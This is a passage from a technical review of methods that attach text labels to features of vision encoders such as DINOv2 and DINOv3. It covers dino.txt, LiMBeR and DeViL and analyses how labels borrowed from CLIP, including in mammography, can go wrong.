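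| DINOv2-B | 98.6 | 78.4 | −20.2 |
| BEiT-B/16 | 98.6 | 78.8 | −19.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 99.4 | 79.4 | −20.0 |

Sammani and colleagues correctly conclude that the concepts are important to the bottleneck, but the intervention changes only the bottleneck, not the original classifier. The five concepts have high weights for the class because their text vectors resemble that of the class name, so removing them lowers the class's score regardless of what the original classifier responded to.

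The nearly identical drops support this reading. The five classifiers differ in architecture and training, so one would expect them to depend on fins or freshwater backgrounds to different degrees. But they share the text encoder, the 50 concepts and the weights between concepts and classes. The remaining accuracy also supports it, since after the intervention the bottleneck still recognised more than three quarters of the images using only concepts written for the other nine classes.

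A second test used 140 ImageNet photographs of birds, half waterbirds and half landbirds. The bottleneck for DINOv2 got 74 right, hardly better than guessing. Setting the bird concepts to zero reduced this to 61, and shrinking all the other concepts to a tenth raised it to 83. Results for the four other classifiers were similar.

The changes are in the hoped-for direction, but the gain is nine photographs. The researchers take the low starting accuracy as a sign that the model relies on water and land in the background. That is an assumption, because these classifiers learned ImageNet's classes, not how to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The starting accuracy may instead be low because MiniLM's vectors for "waterbird" and "landbird" poorly reflect how the two groups differ in photographs.

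Changing the photograph would test the classifier itself. If blurring a goldfish's fins lowered both the classifier's score for "goldfish" and the concept score for "fins", that would support the label in a way that text similarity alone can't.

### Few classes, or none

The number of classes limits both methods. In *WeNLEX*, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) generate explanations for chest X-ray classifiers, which have only a few diagnoses to learn from. They doubt that Sammani and Deligiannis's map would converge with far fewer than 1,000 classes, and point out that it can't handle classifiers that assign several diagnoses to one image.

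TextUnlock works better with few classes because it learns from images as well as names. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes, its bottleneck for a ResNet-50 reached 94.2 per cent accuracy, slightly above the original classifier's 94.0. But ten names fix g in at most ten of its 384 dimensions. The loss hardly constrains the score of a word unrelated to all ten, so the high accuracy does not extend to the concept scores. The loss also assumes that the class probabilities add up to 1, so it would need changing for images with several correct labels.

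The original DINOv2, trained by Oquab and colleagues, has no classes. The DINOv2 models in both studies had been trained further on ImageNet's labels, as had BEiT and ConvNeXtV2, which also began with self-supervised training. Using class names with a purely self-supervised encoder requires first choosing a set of labelled images and training a classifier on it.

The words in the explanation then depend partly on the choice of classes. TextUnlock is unlikely to preserve features that the classifier ignores, such as depth or motion blur, so it is a poor tool for finding out what else DINOv2 has learned.

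Neither method has yet been shown to label individual units. TextUnlock's network takes a whole representation as input and is nonlinear, so the effect of one direction depends on the rest of the image. Sammani and Deligiannis's map is better suited because it moves phrases into the classifier's space, where a developer could compare them with the direction of a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder latent. They suggest using it to label such latents but report no test.

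## Training a text side for a frozen encoder

Captions supply far more words than class names, and they also work for an encoder without a classifier. A developer can leave the vision encoder unchanged and train only a language part on captioned images, without needing CLIP's image encoder. The language part can be a text encoder that scores phrases against images, as CLIP's does, or a language model that writes a description from the image features.

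### Locked-image tuning

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced the text-encoder version, called locked-image tuning, in *LiT*. They froze a pretrained image encoder and used CLIP's contrastive loss to train a text encoder to match it. They argue that web captions are good for learning which words go with which pictures but may be too noisy for learning the best image features, so the two tasks should use different data.

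In a comparison of three set-ups trained on 4 billion image-text pairs, the model with a frozen, pretrained image encoder classified 70.1 per cent of ImageNet images correctly from the class names. Accuracy was 57.2 per cent when training could also change the image encoder, and 50.6 per cent when both encoders started from random weights.

Their best model reached 85.2 per cent after processing 18 billion pairs. With only 300 million pairs the method reached 81.7 per cent, whereas CLIP needed 12.8 billion to reach 76.2. Much of this accuracy comes from the image encoder, which had already been trained on a huge labelled collection. But labels aren't essential, because the method also beat training from scratch when it used a self-supervised image encoder, either DINO or MoCo-v3.

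This design has an advantage for explanation that accuracy figures don't show. The text encoder never receives the image, so it turns each phrase into one fixed vector t, and the score depends on the dot product of t with the frozen representation f. That is a linear probe whose weights come from a sentence instead of labelled examples. Even if the developer adds a linear layer H on the image side, as Zhai and colleagues allow, the phrase still has a direction in the original space:

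(H f) · t = f · (Hᵀ t)

As with Sammani and Deligiannis's map from class names, a developer could compare this direction with that of a neuron or a sparse-autoencoder latent.

### dino.txt: a text encoder for DINOv2

Jose, Moutakanni and colleagues (2024), in *DINOv2 Meets Text*, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2025, applied locked-image tuning to self-supervised encoders. They trained a new text encoder for each one, and a CLIP model from scratch for comparison, all for the same number of steps. The results are percentages:

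| Image encoder | ImageNet accuracy | Correct image found for a caption (COCO) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, frozen | 52.3 | 13.6 |
| I-JEPA, frozen | 67.7 | 20.1 |
| DINO, frozen | 71.3 | 26.5 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 78.8 | 30.2 |
| CLIP, from scratch | 73.0 | 38.0 |

MAE and I-JEPA learn by predicting hidden parts of an image. None of the four frozen encoders was itself trained on captions, yet their ImageNet scores differ by more than 26 points. A result for one self-supervised encoder is therefore weak evidence about another, although differences in size may explain part of the gap.

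DINOv2 beat CLIP at matching images to class names but not at finding images for full captions. It also did badly at segmentation, where the model assigns a class name to every pixel. Its mean intersection over union (mIoU) across classes was 8.3% on the ADE20K dataset.

The cause was probably that the loss used only the class token c, so nothing in training linked the individual patches to words. Jose and colleagues therefore joined c to the average of the N patch vectors fₚ. If we split the text vector into matching halves a and b, the dot product becomes

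c · a + (1/N) Σₚ fₚ · b

Every patch now contributes to the match between image and caption. To segment an image, the model compares each patch with b, the half of the text vector that training matched to the average patch. This change alone raised the ADE20K score to 18.2.

The final method, dino.txt, also places two trainable transformer layers on top of DINOv2. The table shows how the results changed as the researchers added each part:

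| Version | ImageNet | COCO | ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain locked-image tuning | 78.8 | 30.2 | 8.3 |
| With patch average and larger batches | 79.8 | 35.1 | 18.2 |
| With two trainable layers | 79.7 | 42.1 | 20.4 |
| With a larger text encoder and better-balanced images | 81.4 | 45.4 | 20.6 |

The researchers started with a pool of 2.3 billion training pairs and dropped many of the most common texts and images. The model processed about 3.2 billion pairs, counting repeats. Training took 19 hours on 128 A100 graphics cards, compared with 110 hours for a CLIP model that reached 79.0 per cent on the same data.

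Most of the remaining segmentation errors seem to be wrong names rather than wrong outlines. When Jose and colleagues supplied the correct outlines, the ADE20K score rose only to 38.9. In one bathroom photograph, the model labelled the wall "shower".

### The DINOv3 version

Siméoni and colleagues followed the same recipe for DINOv3. They trained the text encoder for a smaller DINOv3 model with about 300 million parameters, which had learned to imitate the one with 7 billion, so its labels don't automatically apply to the large model. They compared it with models of similar size, including SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which both learned from captions:

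| Model | ImageNet | COCO | ADE20K | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 76.6 | 37.1 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| DINOv2 with dino.txt | 81.6 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 27.4 |
| DINOv3 with dino.txt | 82.3 | 45.6 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 83.1 | 55.3 | 10.8 | 16.3 |
| Perception Encoder | 83.5 | 57.1 | 17.6 | 21.4 |

The DINOv3 version is the best of the five at matching words to places in an image, but it is about 10 points behind the newest caption-trained models at matching whole captions. It therefore suits someone who wants to know what a patch shows. *dinov3.seg* (2026) builds a more elaborate segmentation system on it.

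Another option needs less training because it keeps CLIP's text encoder. *Talking to DINO* (2024) trains only a small map from CLIP's text vectors into DINOv2's space and leaves the image features unchanged. *DINOde* (2026) reports that this approach, applied to DINOv3, scores 24.2 on ADE20K and 40.8 on Cityscapes, while its own method scores 25.4 and 45.4. Its comparison includes dino.txt only on DINOv2. Siméoni and colleagues report 24.7 on ADE20K for DINOv3, which is within one point of both methods, although the test procedures may not match. This approach avoids CLIP's image encoder but keeps the weaknesses of its text encoder, including errors on ambiguous words such as "crane".

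### Describing features with a language model: LiMBeR

A text encoder can only score phrases that somebody supplies. A language model can write its own. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, connected frozen image encoders to GPT-J, a frozen language model with 6 billion parameters. Their method, LiMBeR, trains a single linear layer P that turns image features into vectors the language model accepts in place of words. Training minimises

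−Σₖ log p(wₖ | P f, w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the image's caption. The training set was CC3M, which contains about 3 million images with captions from the web.

The researchers chose encoders with increasing amounts of language in their training. BEiT, in the version they used, had learned only to fill in masked parts of images. A variant of ResNet-50 had learned ImageNet's classes, and CLIP had learned from captions. Caption quality is measured by CIDEr, which rewards informative words that also occur in human captions. The other two columns are percentages:

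| Encoder | Caption score (COCO) | Questions answered correctly | Animal named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| BEiT | 22.3 | 31.7 | 13 |
| ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 39.2 | 43 |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3 | 59 |

The question-answering column is almost useless as a measure of what the encoders represent. Given four worked examples, GPT-J answered 37.0 per cent of the questions correctly without any image, about the same as with an untrained encoder. It did worse with BEiT's features than with no image.

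When Merullo and colleagues replaced BEiT with a version further trained on class labels, the caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. The architecture was the same, so the labels must have made the features easier to put into words. In a separate test with linear probes, the original BEiT usually encoded fine categories less well than the other two trained encoders, so the linear layer isn't the only reason for its poor captions.

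Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEiT passes on coarse visual properties but not exact categories. They point out that when its captions named the wrong animal, it was similar to the right one. The average similarity, on a scale based on the WordNet dictionary, was 0.80, the same as for CLIP's mistakes. But any two animals are fairly close in WordNet, so without a figure for randomly chosen animals it is hard to tell how strongly this supports their conclusion.

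BEiT is also not very representative of current self-supervised encoders. *LatentLens* (2026) repeats the experiment by pairing each of DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP with each of three newer language models, OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B. It trains only a small three-layer network between the encoder and the language model, which both stay frozen. The method interprets an image patch by taking its vector inside the language model and looking for similar vectors from words in context. Most patches were interpretable in all nine combinations, although DINOv2 scored below CLIP and SigLIP on one measure. This fits the controlled comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which captions made less difference than CLIP's reputation suggests.

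### Reading several layers: DeViL

LiMBeR describes an encoder's output, while *DeViL* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) was designed to describe the encoder's inner layers and single locations in the image. It trains a 12-layer transformer to turn features from any chosen layer into ten vectors for OPT-125M, a small frozen language model.

CC3M's captions describe whole images, not individual places or layers, so during training the researchers averaged each layer's features over the image while randomly leaving out places and entire layers. This prepared the transformer to work from a single layer or place later. Leaving out layers was essential. The caption score from a CLIP encoder's last layer alone was 4.7 when training didn't leave out layers and 75.9 when it left out both layers and places.

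For one zebra photograph, the descriptions included "zebra" at the last layer of a CLIP ResNet-50, "animal" at a middle layer and "pattern" at an earlier one. Dani and colleagues take such results as evidence that the network builds up from simple features to objects. However, a caption model is likely to produce a general word when it cannot identify the animal, so "animal" may reflect that uncertainty instead of a feature for animals. Comparing the descriptions with crops of the image gives better evidence. Descriptions of early layers matched small crops best, and those of late layers matched larger ones.

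DeViL can also produce a heatmap for any word by computing the word's probability at each location. For the last layer of a ResNet-50, these maps were worse than Grad-CAM's at identifying the pixels that matter for the prediction. Inserting the highlighted pixels gave a score of 0.697, compared with 0.763 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM has an advantage here because it uses the gradients of the class score, while DeViL gets no information about how the classifier uses the features.

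### Do captions impose the writers' view?

Sammani and colleagues object that DeViL and LiMBeR train text to match what annotators want the features to describe, and that this alters the classifier's reasoning. The first objection identifies a serious problem, but the second is wrong if taken literally, because the encoder is frozen and the classifier makes the same predictions as before.

The text side is trained only to match captions to images. If captions seldom mention motion blur, it gets little training signal about how DINOv2 represents blur. It can also match a word to something that often appears alongside what the word describes, such as matching "wedding" to a feature that responds to white dresses.

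Jose and colleagues found signs of this dependence on how people write. Captions often contain "people" but rarely "person", the name ADE20K uses. Replacing the dataset's class names with words closer to the image features raised the segmentation score by up to 2.1 points. Some captions in their pool, such as "click to enlarge", had nothing to do with the picture.

Defenders of caption training can reply that "annotators" is a misleading word for people who write web pages, since nobody asked them to explain a model. More importantly, any labelling method needs a source of words, and the class names that Sammani and colleagues use instead are a much smaller sample of language than billions of captions.

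They can also point out that captions cannot make an encoder represent something it doesn't. Dani and colleagues trained DeViL on the same captions for different encoders, then tested it on a picture containing the written word "pizza". The heatmap for "pizza" highlighted the writing for CLIP encoders but not for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. CLIP is known to respond to writing, so the difference must come from the encoders. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is only one example. As with TextUnlock, a more systematic check would be to change the text side, here by training it on other captions, and compare the labels.

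### Do the added layers do the work?

Trainable layers on the vision side can compute new features, which is why Moayeri and colleagues kept their aligner affine. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, p for whether the left shoe is red and q for whether the right one is. The phrase "odd shoes" fits (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not (0, 0) or (1, 1). No linear score s = αp + βq + γ can express this, because

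s(1, 0) + s(0, 1) = s(0, 0) + s(1, 1)

so the two odd pairs can't both score higher than the two matching pairs. A transformer layer could learn the combination easily. The phrase would then match the right photographs, although no direction in the encoder's own space stands for odd shoes.

The size of the trainable part therefore matters. LiMBeR's single linear layer cannot create such combinations. DeViL trains 88 million parameters, more than three times as many as a ResNet-50 contains. In dino.txt, the two added layers also exchange information between patches, as *Streamlined Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Detection* (2026) describes for the DINOv3 version. When dino.txt labels a bathroom wall "shower", we can't tell whether the context came from DINOv2 or the added layers.

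The best defence is that the added layers get information about the image only through the encoder, so whatever they express was present in its features in some form. This justifies saying that DINOv2's features contain enough information to recognise a shower, but not attaching the label "shower" to a particular neuron or latent.

*Assessing and Learning Alignment of Unimodal Vision and Language Models* (2024) adds alignment layers to DINOv2, trains them on only 23 million image-text pairs, and finds that a question-answering system built on the result beats one built on CLIP in five of seven tasks. An explanation of that system would have to cover the added layers as well.

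For labelling units, the results of Jose and colleagues suggest leaving out the added layers. ImageNet accuracy was practically the same without them (79.8 per cent, against 79.7 with them), though scores fell by 7 points for finding images from captions and by 2 points for segmentation. The text vectors would then lie in the same space as DINOv2's own output, so a developer could compare them directly with latents, which Jose and colleagues did not try. They warn that freezing the vision encoder may weaken the text encoder. On standard text tasks, theirs scored on average 4.2 per cent lower than CLIP's, and another 3.2 per cent lower without the added layers.

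### Words that come from the language model

A language model that has written "the beach" may continue with "building a sandcastle" because the phrases often occur together, even if the encoder detected no sandcastle. Merullo and colleagues call this LM runoff and acknowledge that its full extent cannot be known.

On average, the captions depend on the image features. With an untrained encoder, the caption score dropped to about 5, so language habits alone don't produce good captions. But this result doesn't show that any single word depends on the features, and a person reading an explanation needs to know whether each word does.

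Kravets and colleagues offer more direct evidence for DINOv2. They suppressed a concept at chosen patches after the image features had entered the language model. When they removed "chocolate" from a photograph of a girl, the model described a large amount of food on her face. With CLIP as the encoder, the description still included the cat after they removed "cat" at the right patches. In these examples, the words depended on what DINOv2 supplied at particular places. They are only illustrations, and a large-scale test would be more convincing.

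A simple check would be to compute each word's probability with and without the image features. Suppose "sandcastle" has a probability of 0.30 after "children on the beach building a" when the model receives the features, and 0.28 when it receives only the text. The features added almost nothing, so the word should not count as part of the explanation. If the probability without them were 0.01, the word would deserve much more trust.

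Text encoders such as dino.txt's do not generate text, so they cannot keep adding text in this way. They can still give "sandcastle" a high score for an empty beach, because captions that mention sandcastles usually accompany photographs of beaches.

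## How a borrowed label goes wrong

Some wrong labels come from the words, as when the class name "drake" puts "Rihanna" into the explanation for a duck. Others come from the photographs, as when most photographs of cartons show a cat inside. Taking the words from a second vision model, usually CLIP, adds further errors. CLIP may not represent the feature, or it may respond to something in the images that the target model does not respond to. Even if CLIP represents the feature well, the right word may be missing from the concept bank, or its text vector may match the wrong images.

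### Features that CLIP does not represent

If CLIP's vectors don't encode a feature, CLIP can't match it to a correct word, but the labelling procedure still returns a word. The toy example below uses invented numbers to show how this happens when an aligner translates the feature.

Suppose CLIP encodes dogs but not the fine curly texture that a unit u in the target model responds to. Let t be CLIP's text vector for "dog", with length 1, and let d be the amount of t in CLIP's vector for an image. Both u and d have mean 0 and variance 1 over the photographs used to fit the aligner. Their correlation is 0.6 because many of the dogs have curly coats. Otherwise, u is unrelated to CLIP's vectors.

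If the target model has no dog feature, the aligner can predict d only from u. Least squares picks the weight w that makes the average of (d − wu)² smallest:

w = average(u d) / average(u²) = 0.6

The aligner therefore sends the unit's direction to 0.6t. Its cosine similarity to "dog" is

cos(0.6t, t) = 0.6 / (0.6 × 1) = 1

which looks like a perfect match. In fact u predicts only 0.6² = 36 per cent of the variation in d, so R-squared is 0.36. The weak relationship shows up only in the length of the translated vector, and cosine similarity ignores length.

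Now suppose the target model also has a perfect dog feature. Least squares gives that feature a weight of 1 and u a weight of 0. The aligner learns from a limited number of photographs, which leaves a small random error, so the direction of u might be 0.003 "lamp" + 0.001 "dog". If the two text vectors are at right angles, the similarity to "lamp" is 0.003 / √(0.003² + 0.001²), or about 0.95. The unit gets the label "lamp" with a high score, but an aligner fitted on other photographs would probably produce another word.

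Most real encoders will have a dog feature that is good but imperfect. If it correlates with d at a level r, and has nothing in common with u apart from dogs, the weight of u becomes

w = 0.6 (1 − r²) / (1 − 0.36 r²)

| Target model's dog feature | Weight of u | R-squared for "dog" | Similarity of u to "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Good (r = 0.9) | 0.16 | 0.83 | 1 |
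| Perfect (r = 1) | 0 | 1 | set by noise |

The middle row is the most worrying. The aligner still translates the texture unit as pure "dog" (apart from noise), but R-squared doesn't reveal this error because the aligner now predicts "dog" well.

Labels based on top images fail in a similar way. If u and d have a linear relationship, images that activate the unit 3 standard deviations above its average will have, on average, a "dog" value 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The mean of their CLIP vectors then points towards "dog". Contrast images separated the carton from the cat, but they can't help here. Contrastive Semantic Projection could find smooth-coated dogs and subtract "dog", but it couldn't then recover the texture, because CLIP's vectors contain no information about it.

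Liu and colleagues found pairs of images that are similar in DINO but not in CLIP, and the resemblance is mostly in colour or style. A DINO feature that makes such a pair similar could be a real case of this error, but it might not be, because CLIP may still represent the colour in a few of its dimensions while other differences between the images dominate the overall similarity.

### Biases that come with the words

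CLIP responds to writing in an image, as DeViL's heatmaps for "pizza" showed. Sammani and colleagues warn that labelling through CLIP can import this typographic bias into a DINO model. The transfer is plausible but undemonstrated, because they cite evidence only for the bias in CLIP itself. Demonstrating it would require adding writing to a unit's top images and showing that the label changes while the unit's activation stays the same.

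The labelling method affects how easily the bias could transfer. In CLIP-Dissect and SemanticLens, CLIP processes the photographs directly. So if a DINO unit responds to round red shapes and many of its top images are shop signs, the words on the signs can influence the label even if they have no effect on DINO.

Text-to-Concept's aligner receives only the target model's vector, so if adding a word to a photograph leaves DINO's vector unchanged, the translated vector can't change either. The bias can still enter during training, because the aligner learns to reproduce CLIP's vectors for photographs that contain writing. A DINO feature for flat cardboard packaging could then take on part of CLIP's response to the words printed on packages, just as the texture unit took on part of "dog".

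Whether a borrowed label is correct also depends on the target model. If a unit's top images share a written word, a label based on the word's meaning is probably imported in DINOv2, which hardly learned what written words mean, but could be correct in the largest DINOv3 models.

A search inside CLIP shows more precisely which of its matches go wrong. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 latents on the class tokens of several CLIP models. They estimated how much latent j contributes to the similarity y between an image and a class name as

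Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

which is the latent's activation times the rate at which y changes with it. For each ImageNet class, they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this contribution over images of the class. They then took images of other things that also scored high for the class name, and flagged every latent with

(Rⱼ − μ) / σ > 3

A flagged latent contributes far more to the false match than it normally does to a true one. The researchers inspected the flagged latents by hand and found 21 cases in a ViT-B/16 in which writing caused the false match. They also list 57 cases of spurious correlation, in which CLIP matched a class name to something that merely accompanies the class. These may include 50 that earlier work had already catalogued.

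More detailed prompts, which used the full class name and several sentence templates, made it easier to separate true images from false matches caused by writing in the image. The AUROC rose by 0.117 (standard error 0.033). Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a short word in the image resembles a long prompt less than a one-word prompt. The detailed prompts did not help with false matches caused by spurious correlations (a change of −0.005, standard error 0.012). Longer phrases in the concept bank may therefore protect against CLIP's bias towards written words, but not against its tendency to match a class to its usual surroundings.

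The same researchers named the latents with another CLIP-style model, MobileCLIP-S2, and acknowledge that it may have its own spurious correlations. When the labeller and the target model share a bias, the label can seem to fit especially well. For example, a latent that responds to the printed word "pizza" would get the label "pizza", and a reader would assume the latent responds to the food.

### When the concept bank lacks the right word

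Dreyer and colleagues built their concept bank from the class names of ImageNet-21k, which mostly refer to objects, animals and plants. They then looked for latents that activated strongly but whose top images matched none of the names well. These included latents for clip art, computer-game graphics, maps of US states, watermarks, car logos and the character "O" or "0".

Without a minimum score, each of these latents would still get the name of an object. A watermark latent, for instance, might get the name of whatever the watermarked pictures in the probing set show. A threshold like the one in SemanticLens prevents this, but the developer can't learn from it why no word scored high enough.

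One clue to why a label fails is how similar the latent's top images are to each other. Dreyer and colleagues call this clarity and compute it from the images' MobileCLIP vectors. High clarity with a low score for every word suggests that the images share something missing from the concept bank, so adding words may help. Low clarity is harder to interpret, because the latent may mix several features or its top images may share something that MobileCLIP's vectors don't capture. Clarity can't distinguish these two cases because it is computed with the same model that chooses the label.

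This uncertainty affects a large share of latents. In the CLIP model ViT-L/14, Dreyer and colleagues analysed 17,455 latents that had enough activations to study, and most had low clarity. Clarity correlated at 0.75 with how strongly a latent activated on its top images. Papers usually print galleries of strongly active latents, which therefore make latents in general look easier to name than they are.

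A missing phrase is harder to notice when the bank contains a less precise one. The same study trained a classifier to detect melanoma using a CLIP-style model for skin images. Two of its most influential latents responded to red or pink tones in the background, and the classifier treated these tones as evidence against melanoma. Making the test photographs redder lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5 to 59.9 per cent and raised accuracy on other lesions from 68.1 to 82.8 per cent.

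"Red" would be an accurate label for such a latent but would not reveal the problem. Redness within the lesion can be a legitimate sign of melanoma, as Dreyer and colleagues note, whereas redness around it is an artefact here. To distinguish the two, a concept bank needs a phrase such as "red skin around the lesion", and CLIP has to match that phrase to the right photographs.

### Text vectors that match the wrong images

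Dreyer and colleagues also found 76 false matches caused by ambiguous words, such as "crane", and 78 caused by compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". A unit that responds to construction machinery may get the label "crane", which someone reading a list of ImageNet classes will take to mean the bird. If the vector for "Egyptian cat" leans towards "Egyptian", that label may be the closest match for a unit that responds to statues of pharaohs.

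Fuller descriptions and templates together raised the AUROC by 0.151 for ambiguous words, but by only 0.055 for compound nouns. For ambiguous words, nearly all the gain came from the descriptions. Templates alone added 0.020, with a standard error of 0.032, which makes sense because "an image of a crane" is as ambiguous as "crane".

The study also trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors. These classifiers separated both kinds of false match better than the text vectors did, so CLIP's image encoder often represents the difference and the error comes from the text vector. But the classifiers were more vulnerable to spurious correlations than text was, so replacing a phrase with labelled example images can remove one kind of error and introduce another.

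The researchers searched for failures in one CLIP model and a fifth of ImageNet's training images, so these counts do not measure how often labels fail. Larger CLIP models did better on the collected cases but still made such mistakes.

Text vectors can also fail when there is no ambiguity. In *CHOQOLATE*, Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026) plotted CLIP's scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" on images of cats, dogs and cars. The three scores rose and fell together, and "tail" scored high even when only a cat's face was visible. *CHOQOLATE* also cites earlier work in which parts that were absent but suggested by the image scored about as high as parts that were present.

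The "tail" score evidently measures something closer to "cat or dog" than to a visible tail. A unit that responds to muzzles could therefore get the label "tail" because of a tiny difference between scores. The label would look reasonable next to a row of cat photographs, especially if some showed tails.

Kazmierczak and colleagues accept this overlap. Their classifier, CHOQOLATE, learns to merge concept scores that move together into eight groups and displays each group as a cloud of words. "Hair, muzzle, tail" is a vaguer label than "tail", but closer to what the CLIP scores can support. But eight groups are too few for fine distinctions. With 200 bird species, accuracy was only 34 per cent, although the best competing method with the same number of groups did hardly better.

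### Expert annotations compared with borrowed ones

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measured how far borrowed concept labels differ from expert annotations. It tested CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA. Grounding DINO, which is unrelated to the DINO encoders despite its name, searches an image for whatever a phrase describes, and LLaVA answers questions about images. The images were computer renderings of simple objects (Shapes3D) and photographs of celebrity faces (CelebA) and birds (CUB).

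The first number in the table is precision, the share of a model's positive annotations that are correct. The second is recall, the share of present concepts that the model detects.

| Source of labels | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

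None of the three models is reliable on all three datasets. Grounding DINO's annotations of birds come close to the experts', while nearly half of CLIP's are wrong. CLIP has the highest precision on rendered objects, but about two thirds of its annotations there are wrong. A labeller that works well on one kind of image can therefore be wrong most of the time on another. Larger models may do better.

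Poor concept labels hardly affected some of the concept bottleneck models trained on them. Debole and colleagues compared a bottleneck that learned concepts from CLIP's scores with one that learned them from expert annotations. Both used the same list of concepts:

| Dataset and source of concepts | Class prediction (F1) | Concept accuracy (reported AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, experts | 0.99 | 0.99 |
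| Shapes3D, CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| CUB, experts | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| CUB, CLIP | 0.68 | 0.25 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one number. Debole and colleagues describe the AUC values as AUROC, but an AUROC of 0.31 would be far worse than guessing. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing scores low on rare concepts. Either way, the concepts learned from CLIP are much less accurate than those learned from experts, but the class predictions are almost as good.

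One explanation is leakage, which means that a concept's score carries information about the class that the concept itself does not. To measure it, the researchers sorted the k concepts by how weakly their true values correlate with the class. They then trained one linear classifier on the true values of the first ℓ concepts and another on the bottleneck's scores for the same concepts. If gₗ is the second classifier's advantage in F1, leakage is

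(1 / kZ) Σₗ max(gₗ, 0)

where Z scales the result so that it can't exceed 1. On Shapes3D, leakage was 0.64 for the bottleneck that used CLIP and 0.18 for the one that used expert annotations. The CLIP-based bottleneck thus predicted the class well from concepts that should have said little about it.

On CUB, the CLIP-based bottleneck's leakage was only 0.01, but this doesn't prove that its scores measure the concepts they are named after. The leakage measure is positive only when the scores predict the class better than the true annotations do. If the true annotations already identify a bird's species well, inaccurate scores can carry a lot of unintended information and still show no leakage.

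These results strengthen the suspicion that the attribute scores in Text-to-Concept's bottleneck also contained information beyond the attributes they were named after. They are also a reason not to try to fix a concept bank just by making it longer. Debole and colleagues obtained lower accuracy on CUB than the original papers, which used lists of up to 10,000 generated concepts. Debole and colleagues suggest that a long list lets a bottleneck retain information about the class even if the concepts are meaningless.

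### Images unlike the labeller's training data

The results on Shapes3D are surprising because colours and basic shapes should be easy to name. Debole and colleagues propose that the rendered scenes are too unlike the photographs the labelling models learned from. Each scene also has separate colours for the object, the wall and the floor, so a model could instead be detecting red correctly but assigning it to the wrong surface. Testing the models on photographs of real objects in painted rooms would help distinguish the two explanations.

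Medical researchers usually handle unfamiliar images with a specialist labeller. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (Salahuddin, Dorszewski and colleagues, 2025) adapts CLIP-Dissect to breast X-rays by replacing CLIP with Mammo-CLIP, which was trained on mammograms paired with radiology reports. Two radiologists helped compile the 763 concepts used as labels. Of these, 369 concern mammography, and the rest are everyday words for materials, nature, objects and colours.

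The specialist labeller identified some features convincingly at a coarse level. For one neuron in Mammo-CLIP's image encoder, the top five labels all contained "calcification", and the top five images all showed calcifications, which appear as bright spots. A radiologist confirmed three of the labels but not "secretory calcification", which was not in the images, or "stable calcification", because a single examination cannot establish stability. Salahuddin and colleagues suspect that the keyword determines such matches and the rest of the phrase has little effect.

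A neuron that appeared to respond to breast implants had the same problem. One of its top labels was "peri-implant fluid", which mammograms can't show. Four of its five top images contained implants, but so did half of the 84 images in that probing set. Five images drawn at random would include at least four with implants about 18 per cent of the time. The images alone are therefore weak evidence for the label, especially because the researchers chose this neuron as an example.

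Missing labels are equally hard to interpret. No neuron in the mammography-trained encoder was a good enough match for the phrases about architectural distortion, a subtle change in breast tissue. Salahuddin and colleagues suggest that the encoder failed to learn the concept because it was rare in the training data. Poor text vectors or a probing set with too few clear cases could also explain the missing label.

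Their main comparison asks whether training on mammograms gives an encoder more mammography concepts than training on ImageNet. Both encoders had the same architecture, EfficientNet-B5. The answer depended on who did the labelling and on which images:

| Labeller | Probing images | Encoder with higher concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Each encoder's own image-text model | Mammograms | Mammography-trained |
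| Each encoder's own image-text model | Mammograms and ImageNet photographs | Mammography-trained |
| General CLIP | ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-trained |

The ImageNet-trained encoder matched more mammography concepts when general CLIP was the labeller, although the probing set contained no mammograms. Counting such matches therefore can't establish that an encoder has learned anything about mammography. Salahuddin and colleagues changed both the labeller and the photographs for this test, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. Adding ImageNet photographs while keeping the original labellers did not reverse the result, which suggests that the labeller caused the reversal, but the mixed set still contained mammograms.

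The comparison on mammograms also has a problem on the ImageNet side. Its labeller combined the ImageNet-trained image encoder with a text encoder trained on biomedical text. According to Salahuddin and colleagues, the pair had not yet been trained on matching images and reports. If so, the two encoders had no shared space, and the similarities between their vectors were essentially arbitrary. Labels such as "Shih-Tzu" and "goblet" for neurons tested on mammograms would then reflect the lack of alignment between the labeller's image and text encoders, regardless of what the neurons responded to.

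The rule for counting concepts enlarges such differences. At each layer, a concept counts only if its score reaches the higher of the two encoders' average scores. If one encoder's scores are 1, 2 and 3 and the other's are 11, 12 and 13, the threshold is 12. None of the first encoder's concepts then count, even if its scores rank them correctly.

Other researchers later reproduced the key results and applied the same framework to a ResNet101 classifier built for a breast-screening project and trained on images alone. Its neurons had lower concept scores than Mammo-CLIP's and more labels unrelated to mammography. The researchers suggested that models trained only on images may give clinicians less interpretable explanations.

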